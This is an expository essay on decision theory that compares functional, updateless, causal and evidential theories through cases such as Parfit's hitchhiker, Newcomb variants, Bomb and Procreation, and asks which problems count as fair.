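A causal or evidential agent in the desert would therefore gladly bind itself to pay. A functional agent pays without having bound itself, even though it is already in the city and knows that refusing won't send it back. When it considers refusing, it imagines its decision function outputting "refuse", and so imagines the driver detecting this and leaving it in the desert.

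Newcomb's problem has the same structure when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate that a causal or evidential agent can expect about $11,000 from these boxes. If it first binds itself to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million, it can expect $990,010. An agent that acts as though it had made this commitment can expect the same amount.

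Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that intuitions differ because refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved your life. If they are right, the hitchhiker case supports functional decision theory (FDT) less than it appears to, since a causal agent that cared about keeping its word would pay too.

They also argue that information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. An evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, because it takes one box only when it can't see what is inside. A functional agent doesn't need the blindfold, since it takes one box either way.

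### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

A defender of the standard theories could say that nothing is wrong with an agent that does badly only because it cannot bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view in 2004. Meacham calls this view the Binding Principle and rejects it in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010).

Their case for the principle, Satan's Apple, involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any single piece can't change whether her total number of pieces is finite or infinite, so each piece looks worth taking. She takes them all and ends up with −9.

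If Eve could bind herself, she would take, say, the first thousand pieces and stop. No finite number is best, so Meacham has the theory permit any choice close enough to the upper limit. According to the Binding Principle, this result shows only that binding is useful. A causal theorist could say the same about Newcomb's problem and about CDT's recommendation that agents replace CDT.

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "able to bind oneself". An agent might have extra options, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of some plan, and these are what the Binding Principle concerns. Or it might have the willpower, like McClennen's resolute chooser, to carry out a plan that it would later abandon if it followed its decision theory.

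Meacham's own proposal, usually called cohesive decision theory, requires neither. A comprehensive strategy specifies an act for every decision problem an agent could face, and the agent always follows the strategy that is best according to its initial beliefs. The causal version of the proposal compares strategies by their effects, and the evidential version compares them by their news value. An agent following either version has already taken account of the commitments it would have wanted to make at the beginning.

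### How much earlier?

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also judges plans from an earlier standpoint. In the hitchhiker problem, a UDT agent compares "pay if rescued" with "refuse if rescued", and it makes the same comparison after being rescued. Unlike the causal version of Meacham's proposal, UDT treats the plan as the output of a program, so changing the plan also changes what any copy or accurate model of that program does.

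FDT gets a similar result slightly differently. In its published formula, an observation determines only which output of the decision function the agent is setting, so the calculation still includes situations that the agent now knows it isn't in. In the city, the agent sets its output for "I have been rescued", and its calculation still includes the possibility that the driver left it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer a version that chooses whole plans, but as far as they can tell this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

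The main differences, including those from the successor that a causal agent would build, are these:

| Theory | Beliefs used to compare plans | What changes with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Son-of-CDT | Those held at the moment of the switch | Whatever the switch causes |
| Cohesive CDT | Those held at the start | Whatever the plan causes |
| Cohesive EDT | Those held at the start | Whatever the plan is evidence about |
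| UDT and FDT | Those held before the observation | Whatever depends on the output of the agent's program |

The answer can depend on the point in time from which the agent judges its options. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a DNA sample taken at the agent's birth. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that a causal agent would then favor taking both boxes from any point after its birth. If acting as it would have committed means keeping the commitments it would have made during its life, a causal agent still loses the million.

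An agent's choice of plan also depends on what it thinks the plan affects. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT that takes one box in both forms of Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin with the same source code, because changing its own rule doesn't physically change its twin's. FDT cooperates because it treats both rules as consequences of the same program.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which this wider notion of dependence leads to strange advice. A woman is considering having children and knows that it would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't have had her, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have children. This goes beyond keeping the commitments she might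 have made, because she had to exist before she could commit to anything, so no commitment could have helped her.

It is also unclear which predictions depend on the agent's program. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast. An agent that follows FDT could reply that committing in advance wouldn't have changed her forecast either, unless she would have noticed the commitment.

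His objection about calculators is harder to answer. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two run the same algorithm if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, and different algorithms if it has the same meaning. MacAskill argues that no physical fact determines which algorithm a machine is running, and therefore that none determines what FDT recommends.

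### Is FDT reflectively stable?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is, "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", where a fair problem is roughly one that rewards agents only for how they behave in it. They support this with the example of mechanical blackmail, in which a blackmailer can start a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless it pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the agents that would refuse will pay, an agent disposed to refuse loses $900 on average, while an agent disposed to pay loses $1,000.

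A functional agent therefore refuses to pay even after it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It also doesn't want to switch temporarily to CDT and pay, because it expects that it would be blackmailed more often if it were an agent that would make that switch. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

A short argument makes it plausible that the theory is stable, though this example doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent's results depend only on its plan, and it already follows the plan that scores best by a certain set of beliefs. A successor with the same plan would gain nothing, and one with a different plan couldn't score higher by those beliefs. The agent therefore has no reason to create a successor.

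Each part of this argument can fail. The being with the alphabetical boxes rewards a way of choosing rather than a plan, so even a functional agent would rewrite itself to save the child. An agent might also be unable to work out which plan is best. And if it judged the successor by what it had learned since choosing the plan, the successor might look better.

Nobody has turned this argument into a general theorem about FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had no formal definition of a fair problem and no general method for working out what depends on a decision function's output. They report only that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about self-modification doesn't apply here, because it excludes predictors that read the agent's policy.

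Yudkowsky and Soares say that a representation theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT. The theorem derives expected-utility maximization from simpler rules about preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this, because an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while keeping its other mathematical beliefs may no longer have coherent probabilities. Even if the theorem applies, it concerns how an agent values its options and doesn't show that the agent would keep its decision theory.

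Yudkowsky and Soares also considered an agent that compares other decision functions at each choice and copies the one that would do best, in effect modifying itself every time. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor has modeled the function the agent really uses. To see any benefit in copying a one-boxer, the agent has to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function took one box. This is the same mathematical impossibility that a functional agent has to imagine.

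### The bomb

MacAskill's main objection is a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means slowly burning to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

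CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb, because if the agent's function output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and Left would be empty. FDT therefore violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

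The case is clearest when the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw the bomb. Otherwise, an agent might adopt a plan that makes every forecast wrong, such as taking Left only when it contains a bomb. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the same problem with the transparent boxes by basing the prediction on the agent's rule for responding to what it sees, while Meacham excludes plans that would make every forecast wrong.

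| | Correct prediction | Mistake (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Would take Left on seeing a bomb | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
| Would take Right on seeing a bomb | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a forum essay, is one of several replies to MacAskill. Defenders of FDT evaluate the two plans before anyone knows what the predictor has done. If *V* is the value of the agent's life in dollars, the expected losses are:

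$$10^{-24} \times V \quad \text{(would take Left)}$$

$$(1 - 10^{-24}) \times 100 \approx 100 \quad \text{(would take Right)}$$

The plan to take Left is better unless the agent values its life, *V*, at more than about $10²⁶. If *V* is $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, the plan costs an average of $10⁻¹⁸. People accept much greater risks of death to save $100. On this view, Bomb is not a good objection to FDT, because a good bet can still lose.

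The calculation shows that an agent should want to be disposed to take Left. The comparison with a bet is less convincing, because someone who has lost a bet usually can't do anything about it, while the agent facing the bomb can still pay $100 to save its life. It has to decide whether a possibility it knows to be false should outweigh a death it can prevent.

Schwarz makes the same complaint about milder cases. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once, and calls it insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. This person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't an option. Schwarz admits he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

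He also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. As with "Why ain'cha rich?", the answer depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who have already received the blackmail letter, causal agents do better, and functional agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive it.

Schwarz would rather change what an agent wants than how it decides. A causal agent with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay her, and one that cares about its twin won't defect against it in a prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises.

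### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" mixes several questions. One can evaluate an act, a disposition, a character or a decision procedure, and the best disposition, for example, need not lead to the best act. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb about opening moves than by thinking only about checkmate.

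He prefers a view called global CDT, which evaluates each of these by its own causal effects. In Bomb, it was best to be disposed to take Left before the prediction, but the best act now is to take Right. In the hitchhiker problem, it is best to be disposed to pay, but the best act once in the city is to keep the money. Global CDT therefore explains the advantage of functional agents without implying that anyone in Bomb should take Left and burn to death.

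On this view, an agent still has reason to change itself. It should acquire the disposition to pay before the driver arrives, and paying her is then an example of Parfit's "rational irrationality". Global CDT therefore explains well why an agent should prepare for predictors, but it doesn't help an agent that learns about a predictor only after the predictor has acted.

Commitment theory, the proposal to treat FDT as a theory of what to commit to, also doesn't imply that taking the bomb is rational. An agent resolves once, as early as it can, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It then pays drivers and refuses blackmailers because it has resolved to, even if it thinks each act is a mistake when considered alone. After this one change, it doesn't need to change itself again for each new predictor.

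People can make resolutions like this to some extent. Someone who decides at night to get up early often does, even though she no longer wants to in the morning. Whether anyone could keep one in front of the bomb is a psychological question. Like Son-of-CDT, a causal agent's resolution would also not cover predictions made before the agent adopted it. If the agent extends the resolution to them anyway, it is relying on something other than CDT.

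### The agent that may be a simulation

Cooper and colleagues examine whether a causal agent could make the same choices without committing to anything. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. A simulated agent that takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B.

Suppose the agent gives each possibility a 50% chance and cares about the money that the real agent receives. By causal reasoning, the advantage of taking one box is:

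$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

It therefore takes one box, and would do so whenever it thought the chance of being the simulation was above about 0.1%.

These chances are harder to assign when the predictor is less accurate. Imagine that she is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and runs a simulation if it lands tails. The agent could reason that it would face the choice either way and give heads and tails equal credence, which makes its chance of being the simulation one quarter. Or it could count the agents who face the choice, one after heads and two after tails, and conclude that the chance is one third. Philosophers disagree in the same way about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which someone wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't tell which waking it is. Cooper and colleagues mainly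 build on the second approach, known as thirding. In this example, a causal agent takes one box on either approach.

Their question is how far this can be extended. They describe each problem by how the other party's probability of choosing an option depends on the agent's probability *p* of choosing it. In one example, a twin cooperates with probability

$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

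The twin would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of the agent and, five times out of six, did what most of them did. The agent can therefore treat her as though she were running them. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence is differentiable, an agent can adopt beliefs about where it might be that make CDT permit the plan that was best in advance. For some dependences with sudden jumps, no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always work.

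CDT may also permit worse plans under the same beliefs. Suppose the simulated agent in Bomb also sees a bomb, and an agent uses thirding. If it is disposed to take Left, a real agent like it almost never sees a bomb, so when it sees one, it concludes that it is almost certainly the simulation. CDT then approves of taking Left, because doing so protects the real agent. If it is disposed to take Right, a real agent like it nearly always sees a bomb, so it gives itself about a 50% chance of being real. CDT then approves of taking Right, because taking Left would carry about a 50% risk of burning to death to save $100. CDT therefore approves of whichever disposition the agent already has, so an agent disposed to take Right would have no reason to change when it saw the bomb.

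The argument also requires the agent to take seriously the possibility that it exists only inside a prediction. This is reasonable when the predictor runs a detailed simulation, but harder to accept when the predictor is a driver reading someone's face. MacAskill could stipulate that the agent facing the bomb knows it is not being simulated, in which case it should pay the $100 according to CDT.

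### Which beliefs bind the agent?

An agent that acts as it would have committed has to use some set of beliefs to choose the commitment. If it uses everything it knows once it reaches the city, it won't pay the driver. If it uses its original beliefs, it may have to keep a commitment based on possibilities it has since ruled out.

For example, suppose an agent began with a 1% credence in a being that pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would burn the first $1,000 they found. By those beliefs, the plan to burn the money was worth

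$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 9{,}000$$

The agent then learns for certain that no such being exists, and later finds $1,000. An agent that chooses plans by its original beliefs burns the money. It also won't want to replace its decision theory, because it judges any replacement by the same beliefs, so it keeps acting on a bad guess.

A later standpoint would avoid this loss but bring back the causal agent's problem, since the agent would treat predictions made before that point as fixed. The standpoint would have to come after the agent learned that the being doesn't exist but before the driver's judgment, and there may be no such time.

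Mathematical knowledge raises the same difficulty. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails.

Now suppose she uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with an odd digit counting as tails, and the digit is odd. An agent that starts out uncertain about the digit will pay. A standard probability function assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so an agent that starts from one sees no chance of getting the $10,000 and refuses. UDT and FDT need the agent to start out uncertain about some mathematics, or at least about what its own program will do, and their basic rules don't determine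 how uncertain it should be.

A person has no clear starting point. Her beliefs at five, fifteen and twenty-five would have led her to different commitments, and she can't decide which to keep just by resolving to act as she would have committed.

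## Is punishing a decision theory different from punishing a choice?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT) is stable in fair problems, and they count Newcomb's problem as fair. If they are right, a theory is faulty if an agent using it would change it for Newcomb's predictor, but not merely because the agent would change it to escape a predictor that punishes the decision procedure itself. If the distinction between these cases fails, defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) can excuse its losses in Newcomb's problem as easily as defenders of any theory can excuse its losses to a predictor that punishes agents for using it.

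### Acts, decisions and algorithms

Yudkowsky classifies problems by which facts about an agent help to determine what it gets.

| What can affect the outcome | Yudkowsky's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only acts the agent has already performed | Action-determined | A shop that charges people for what they take |
| Which choice the agent is the type to make | Decision-determined | Newcomb's problem |
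| How the agent arrives at its choice | Not algorithm-invariant | The alphabetical boxes |

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because an agent that performs an act was the type of agent that would perform it. In both classes, agents that make the same choices get the same treatment, however they reason.

Yudkowsky classifies a problem by how it works, not by who has done well in it. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day, but so far only people with the first genotype have taken it. In the records, everyone who chose A was ill for a week and everyone who chose B was ill for a month, so the outcome appears to depend only on the choice. But someone who knows she has the other genotype would be foolish to take A. The problem isn't decision-determined, because an accurate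 description of how it works has to mention genotypes. The smoking lesion problem isn't decision-determined either, since the lesion kills people whatever they choose. A decision-determined problem can involve chance, so a predictor who is right 90% of the time about every kind of agent still presents one.

Yudkowsky then imagines Gloria, an agent who is told exactly how a decision-determined problem works. She calculates what each type of chooser can expect to get, then chooses as the best-off type does. On these problems no other agent can do better on average, and Gloria never wishes she had a different decision theory. The same is true of a causal agent on action-determined problems, where Gloria only equals it. Yudkowsky claims that a causal agent expecting decision-determined problems would wish to be like Gloria, and would resolve to do whatever she would do. He doesn't claim at this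 point that she is rational.

### Alphabetical decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares use a deliberately silly rule, alphabetical decision theory, to illustrate a biased problem. Its followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They do badly in almost every situation, but a predictor could make them richer than anyone else by identifying them, paying each one $1,000,000 and fining everyone who follows another rule. A predictor could favor any other rule in the same way, so no theory can win against every possible predictor.

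A predictor that rewards a decision rule is different from one that rewards the option the rule selects. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* compares paying $10 to any agent that chooses X with paying only agents that choose X *because* it comes first in the alphabet. An agent that chooses X for the money can earn it only under the first offer.

An agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option might complain that it is treated unfairly, because the best option is seldom first in the alphabet. This complaint is unconvincing because the agent would get the same outcome as anyone else if it chose the best option. Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal theorist's complaint about Newcomb's problem is unconvincing for the same reason.

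Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. The first condition excludes losses caused by bad information. The words "in that problem" exclude cases like Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon pays agents for what they would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that a predictor was unfair if she scanned an agent's brain and punished it for following CDT, but they say that Newcomb's predictor punishes two-boxers.

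They also object to the causal theorist's claim that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The claim can explain why a theory with known faults sometimes wins, such as alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad answers in most problems, or evidential decision theory (EDT), which gives a bad answer in the smoking lesion problem. But FDT avoids that mistake by smoking in the lesion problem, and it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Using the claim against FDT therefore assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

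The definition of fairness has shifted. In Yudkowsky's 2010 version, a decision-determined problem can depend only on choices that the agent definitely faces at some point. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends a letter to an agent that would refuse to pay, so that agent never faces the choice that protects it. A hitchhiker left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay in the city. Read strictly, the 2010 version therefore excludes some of the cases in which FDT does better than both older theories. *Fair problem class* lets outcomes depend on policies as well as choices, and the draft of the FDT paper that Schwarz refereed also counted counterfactual behavior. The extension is natural, because how an agent would respond to a threat is a fact about its behavior even if nobody threatens it. But it also adds FDT's best cases to the class of problems on which its defenders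 want to judge it.

### Does Newcomb's problem already penalize rational agents?

In his referee report, Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behavior. If it means that behavior is evidence about the outcome, then the smoking lesion problem, where evidential agents do best, can be as fair as Newcomb's problem, since refraining from smoking is good evidence of survival. If it means that behavior causes the outcome, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what agents get depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which they can't control. FDT's defenders need a third kind of dependence that connects a choice to an accurate forecast of it but not to a lesion. Schwarz concludes that FDT beats its rivals in fair problems only if "fair" is defined in a way tailored to FDT.

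Yudkowsky considers a related objection. The purpose of making decisions is to compare the effects of possible acts and bring about good ones. A predictor who responds to the decision itself introduces an effect unrelated to this purpose, much as someone would by paying people to believe that the sky is green. According to this objection, losing money to such a predictor would not be a sign of bad reasoning.

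His answer is Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver is selfish, a rescue would cost her $20 in food and gas, and a grateful passenger would pay her $100. She expects to gain by stopping whenever she thinks the chance of payment is above one in five. She isn't rewarding irrationality, and she needs no opinion on whether keeping promises is rational. To her, hitchhikers are like sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when she takes them to the city. Anyone who can guess what other people will do has reason to treat them differently based on those guesses, so problems of this kind arise without anyone designing them.

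The example is a good answer to the objection that such problems are contrived, but a selfish motive doesn't make a test of someone's reasoning fair. An insurer might charge people with a certain gene more, purely for profit, and nobody would infer that those people had reasoned badly. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people don't control their genes, whereas an agent does control whether it pays the driver. The causal theorist can agree about the payment and still deny that the agent, once in the city, has any control over what the driver predicted, so the two sides again disagree about what depends on a choice.

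A causal theorist might add that real people judge one another mainly by past conduct. If the driver only looks up the hitchhiker's reputation, the problem is action-determined, and a causal agent can do well by paying today so that other drivers will stop for it later. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the reputation argument fails if the other party can also anticipate the agent's reasoning. Suppose a causal agent will play Newcomb's problem exactly five times. In the fifth round it has no reason to protect its reputation, so it will take both boxes. The predictor knows this and leaves the box empty, whatever happened earlier. The agent then gains nothing by taking one box in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

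Besides reputation, people rely on faces and voices, which reveal some intentions. Yudkowsky argues that even a slight dependence on such signs, say 0.0001, makes CDT's calculations slightly wrong. When the problem is how much money to invest, for example, a small error slightly changes the choice. But these signs don't track choices perfectly. Some people may blush more because of how they think, and some sincerely believe they will pay when they won't. Yudkowsky therefore concedes that the hitchhiker's problem isn't purely decision-determined, and Gloria has no answer to it unless the driver is an ideal predictor. If a slight dependence on future choices matters, a slight dependence on ways of thinking should matter too. The driver may then be punishing not only non-payers but also, to a small extent, a way of deciding.

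We can still justify drawing the line at decision-determined problems without simply assuming FDT. Alphabetical decision theory does well on the problems designed for it only by doing badly elsewhere, but Gloria loses nothing by taking account of forecasts, because she matches the causal agent on every action-determined problem. If outcomes can depend on the algorithm itself, no theory can do best on every problem. Decision-determined problems are therefore the widest of Yudkowsky's classes on which a single way of choosing might always do best, which makes the class interesting to anyone designing an agent. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still deny that doing best on these problems is what makes a choice rational.

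### Acting differently from a copy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that causes trouble for their own definition. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy acts. Suppose, for example, that each player must press a red or a green button, that the copy receives the same information as the player, and that the fine is $100.

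| | Copy presses red | Copy presses green |
|---|---|---|
| Player presses red | Pays $100 | Pays nothing |
| Player presses green | Pays nothing | Pays $100 |

This rule mentions only which buttons get pressed. A causal agent who works out that the copy will press red can press green and pay nothing. Fiona can't do this, because in working out what the copy will press she is working out what she will press herself. She pays $100 whichever button that is. (The punisher must also keep Fiona and the copy from finding out which of them is the player. If they could tell, they could both follow a plan in which the player presses green and the copy presses red.)

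The case separates two requirements for decision-determined problems that Yudkowsky treats as equivalent. The first is that each step of the problem may refer to agents only through their choices, and the game seems to satisfy this. The second is that a given choice must lead to the same results for every agent, which isn't true here. If the copy presses red, green is safe for a causal agent, but if Fiona were the type to press green, the copy would press green too.

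A causal theorist would deny that the results differ. The copy presses red, so anyone who presses green pays nothing, including Fiona. She loses because she pressed the wrong button. On this view, the game is fair and FDT fails it, while Newcomb's problem is unfair and CDT's failure there proves nothing. FDT's defenders reverse both verdicts. Each side judges which problems are fair using its existing view of what depends on a choice, so fairness can't settle the disagreement without further argument.

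Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her results with those of a causal agent in a corresponding game, where the punisher keeps a copy of the causal agent instead. Each agent always loses its own game, so neither theory gains an advantage. This comparison is sensible when the corresponding game is easy to find. But they acknowledge that they have no principled, general way to construct one, and that some problems may not have one. Until there is such a method, a defender of any theory can respond to a loss by calling the problem unfair and claiming that a corresponding problem exists for rival theories.

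### The father who followed FDT

Schwarz's Procreation case has much the same structure as the game with Fiona's copy. A functional agent has children, even though they make it miserable, because its father also followed FDT and would probably have had none if FDT advised against it. A causal agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

One reader objected on Schwarz's blog that the story requires an endless line of ancestors. If the father had children because of what he believed about *his* father, the grandfather must have reasoned the same way, and the first person in the line would have had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he never meant the match between father and child to be certain, so an ancestor who had children by mistake, or for some other reason, could have started the line.

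In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn makes a different objection, that Procreation punishes agents simply for following FDT. A causal agent can remain childless without penalty, but a functional agent disposed to be childless would probably never have existed. Heighn illustrates this with two variants: ProcreationCDT, in which the father followed CDT, and Procreation\*, in which he followed whichever theory the agent follows.

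Heighn says that functional agents in ProcreationCDT stay childless and live happily, while causal agents stay childless and don't exist. This isn't right. A father who followed CDT would have had no children whatever theory his child was going to follow, so functional agents probably wouldn't exist either. The results should be:

| The father followed | Functional agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
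| FDT (Procreation) | Exists, miserable | Exists, happy |
| CDT (ProcreationCDT) | Probably never exists | Probably never exists |
| The agent's own theory (Procreation\*) | Exists, miserable | Probably never exists |

Swapping the names of the theories doesn't reverse the result, which illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about finding counterparts. Procreation\* is a better comparison. In that case, the father serves as a forecast of the agent's own choice, much as Newcomb's predictor does. Agents who follow functional decision theory do better because they prefer a miserable life to not existing.

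The writer omnizoid, who had called FDT crazy, replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that Procreation does not directly punish anyone for following FDT. He said FDT agents could do better by following CDT and remaining childless. Heighn replied that following CDT was not an option because the only choice was whether to have children.

Heighn is right that "follow CDT" is not on the list of options, but omnizoid doesn't need it to be. The list includes remaining childless, which is what makes the causal agent happy. Omnizoid does need to assume that an agent that already exists would still exist if it chose to have no children, so its father's choice is irrelevant. He also needs to assume that a decision theory should be judged by what it recommends to someone in that position. Given these premises, it doesn't matter whether the problem is fair.

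Heighn needs to reject the first of those premises and hold that a functional agent's decision also determines what its father did. Heighn also needs a reason to disregard problems in which the same choice has different results for followers of different theories. Otherwise, the case would undermine Heighn's view that asking which agent to be is the same as asking which choice to make. If the father followed FDT, the best kind of agent to be is a causal agent who has no children. A functional agent can also choose not to have children, but by its own reasoning it would not get the same results.

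If following CDT *were* an option, FDT might well recommend it. Suppose the agent gets a chance to switch to CDT that its father never had. The agent then learns nothing from accepting about what FDT recommended to its father, so it can switch, stay childless and still expect to have been born. If its father had received the same offer, the agent would have to consider what he would have done with it. This reasoning assumes that FDT can vary its answer to one problem while keeping its answer to another fixed. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain whether it can.

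In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid says that agents who take his advice in Procreation "objectively do better". But he also holds that decision theories are not theories of what is good for the agent, and that the causal agent's poor results in Newcomb's problem don't count against CDT. If so, good results in Procreation shouldn't count in CDT's favor. He is more convincing when he says that someone who already exists has no reason to make herself miserable in order to have been born.

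His other main example avoids the complaint about fairness. A predictor creates only people who she expects will cut off their own legs, and the people she creates would rather live without legs than never have existed. She responds only to her forecast of their choice, not to the theory they follow, so the wider definitions of fairness allow the case. FDT recommends cutting off one's legs. Heighn accepts this, arguing that the agent's decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, where deciding to keep the legs would have prevented the agent's creation. Omnizoid objects that people make decisions only after they exist, when no decision can stop them from having been created. Heighn can set Procreation aside as unfair, but still has to defend the same kind of advice in this case, which is fair by FDT's own standard.

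## Can any decision theory be safe from every predictor, and when does switching pay?

Functional decision theory (FDT) can do worse than a rival even in problems that meet its defenders' definition of fairness. No other theory does best against every predictor either, because a predictor could give $1,000,000 to everyone except that theory's followers.

This predictor punishes agents for their decision procedure, so a defender of T can dismiss her as unfair. But a similar argument also threatens the hope a defender might still have that T does best whenever outcomes depend only on what agents do.

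### A prize that depends on the theory's advice

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes two boxes, of which the agent may take only one. The transparent box contains $1,000. Whoever sets up the problem works out which choices the decision theory T permits, and puts $2,000 in the opaque box only if T doesn't permit taking it. The agent knows this rule.

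| T permits taking | Opaque box | Followers of T get | Another agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Whatever T permits, some other rule does at least as well and sometimes better. If T permits either box, a follower who takes the transparent one gets as much as anyone, but T also permits taking the empty one. Tossing a fair coin doesn't help, because if T recommends the toss, it permits taking the opaque box, so that box is empty and a follower gets $500 on average. Adding an exception to T for this problem doesn't help either, because the amended theory is a new theory with its own version of the problem.

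In FDT's version of the problem, a functional agent reasons that if FDT recommended the opaque box, the box would be empty. It therefore takes the $1,000, although it can infer from its own choice that the opaque box contains $2,000. A causal agent can make the same inference about FDT and take the $2,000.

In the version built around causal decision theory (CDT), the agent is in much the same position as the man in Death in Damascus, because whichever box it expects to take, the other looks better. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a form of CDT that permits nothing here, but that form also gives its followers no advice.

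The person who fills the boxes needs to know what T recommends but nothing about the agent who will choose, so every agent faces the same boxes with the same contents. Followers of T therefore can't say, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that the agents who ended up richer had better options.

One could reply that the agents still face different problems because each knows which theory it follows, and so they may hold different beliefs about the opaque box even if their surroundings and observations are the same. If a proper comparison requires agents to share all their beliefs, the proof fails. But as Skalse points out, that requirement would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent that knows it will take one box is confident that the opaque box is full, while a causal agent that knows it will take both is confident that it is empty. One-boxers who point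 to their greater wealth therefore can't easily use this reply.

Another reply is that T's advice is good even though its followers end up poorer. If T recommended the opaque box, they would get nothing, so no recommendation from T could get them more than $1,000. Skalse finds this plausible but notes the odd consequence that the rival who takes the $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either, so the right choice must depend on which theory the agent follows. A functional theorist can accept this more easily than a causal theorist can, because under FDT the effects of a choice already depend on where else the agent's procedure is running.

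### Anti-Newcomb problems

The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* adapts Newcomb's problem in a similar way. Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, also takes one box in the original problem. In the adapted version, the predictor says that before the agent arrived, she simulated an agent following TDT in this problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. Box A contains $1,000 as usual.

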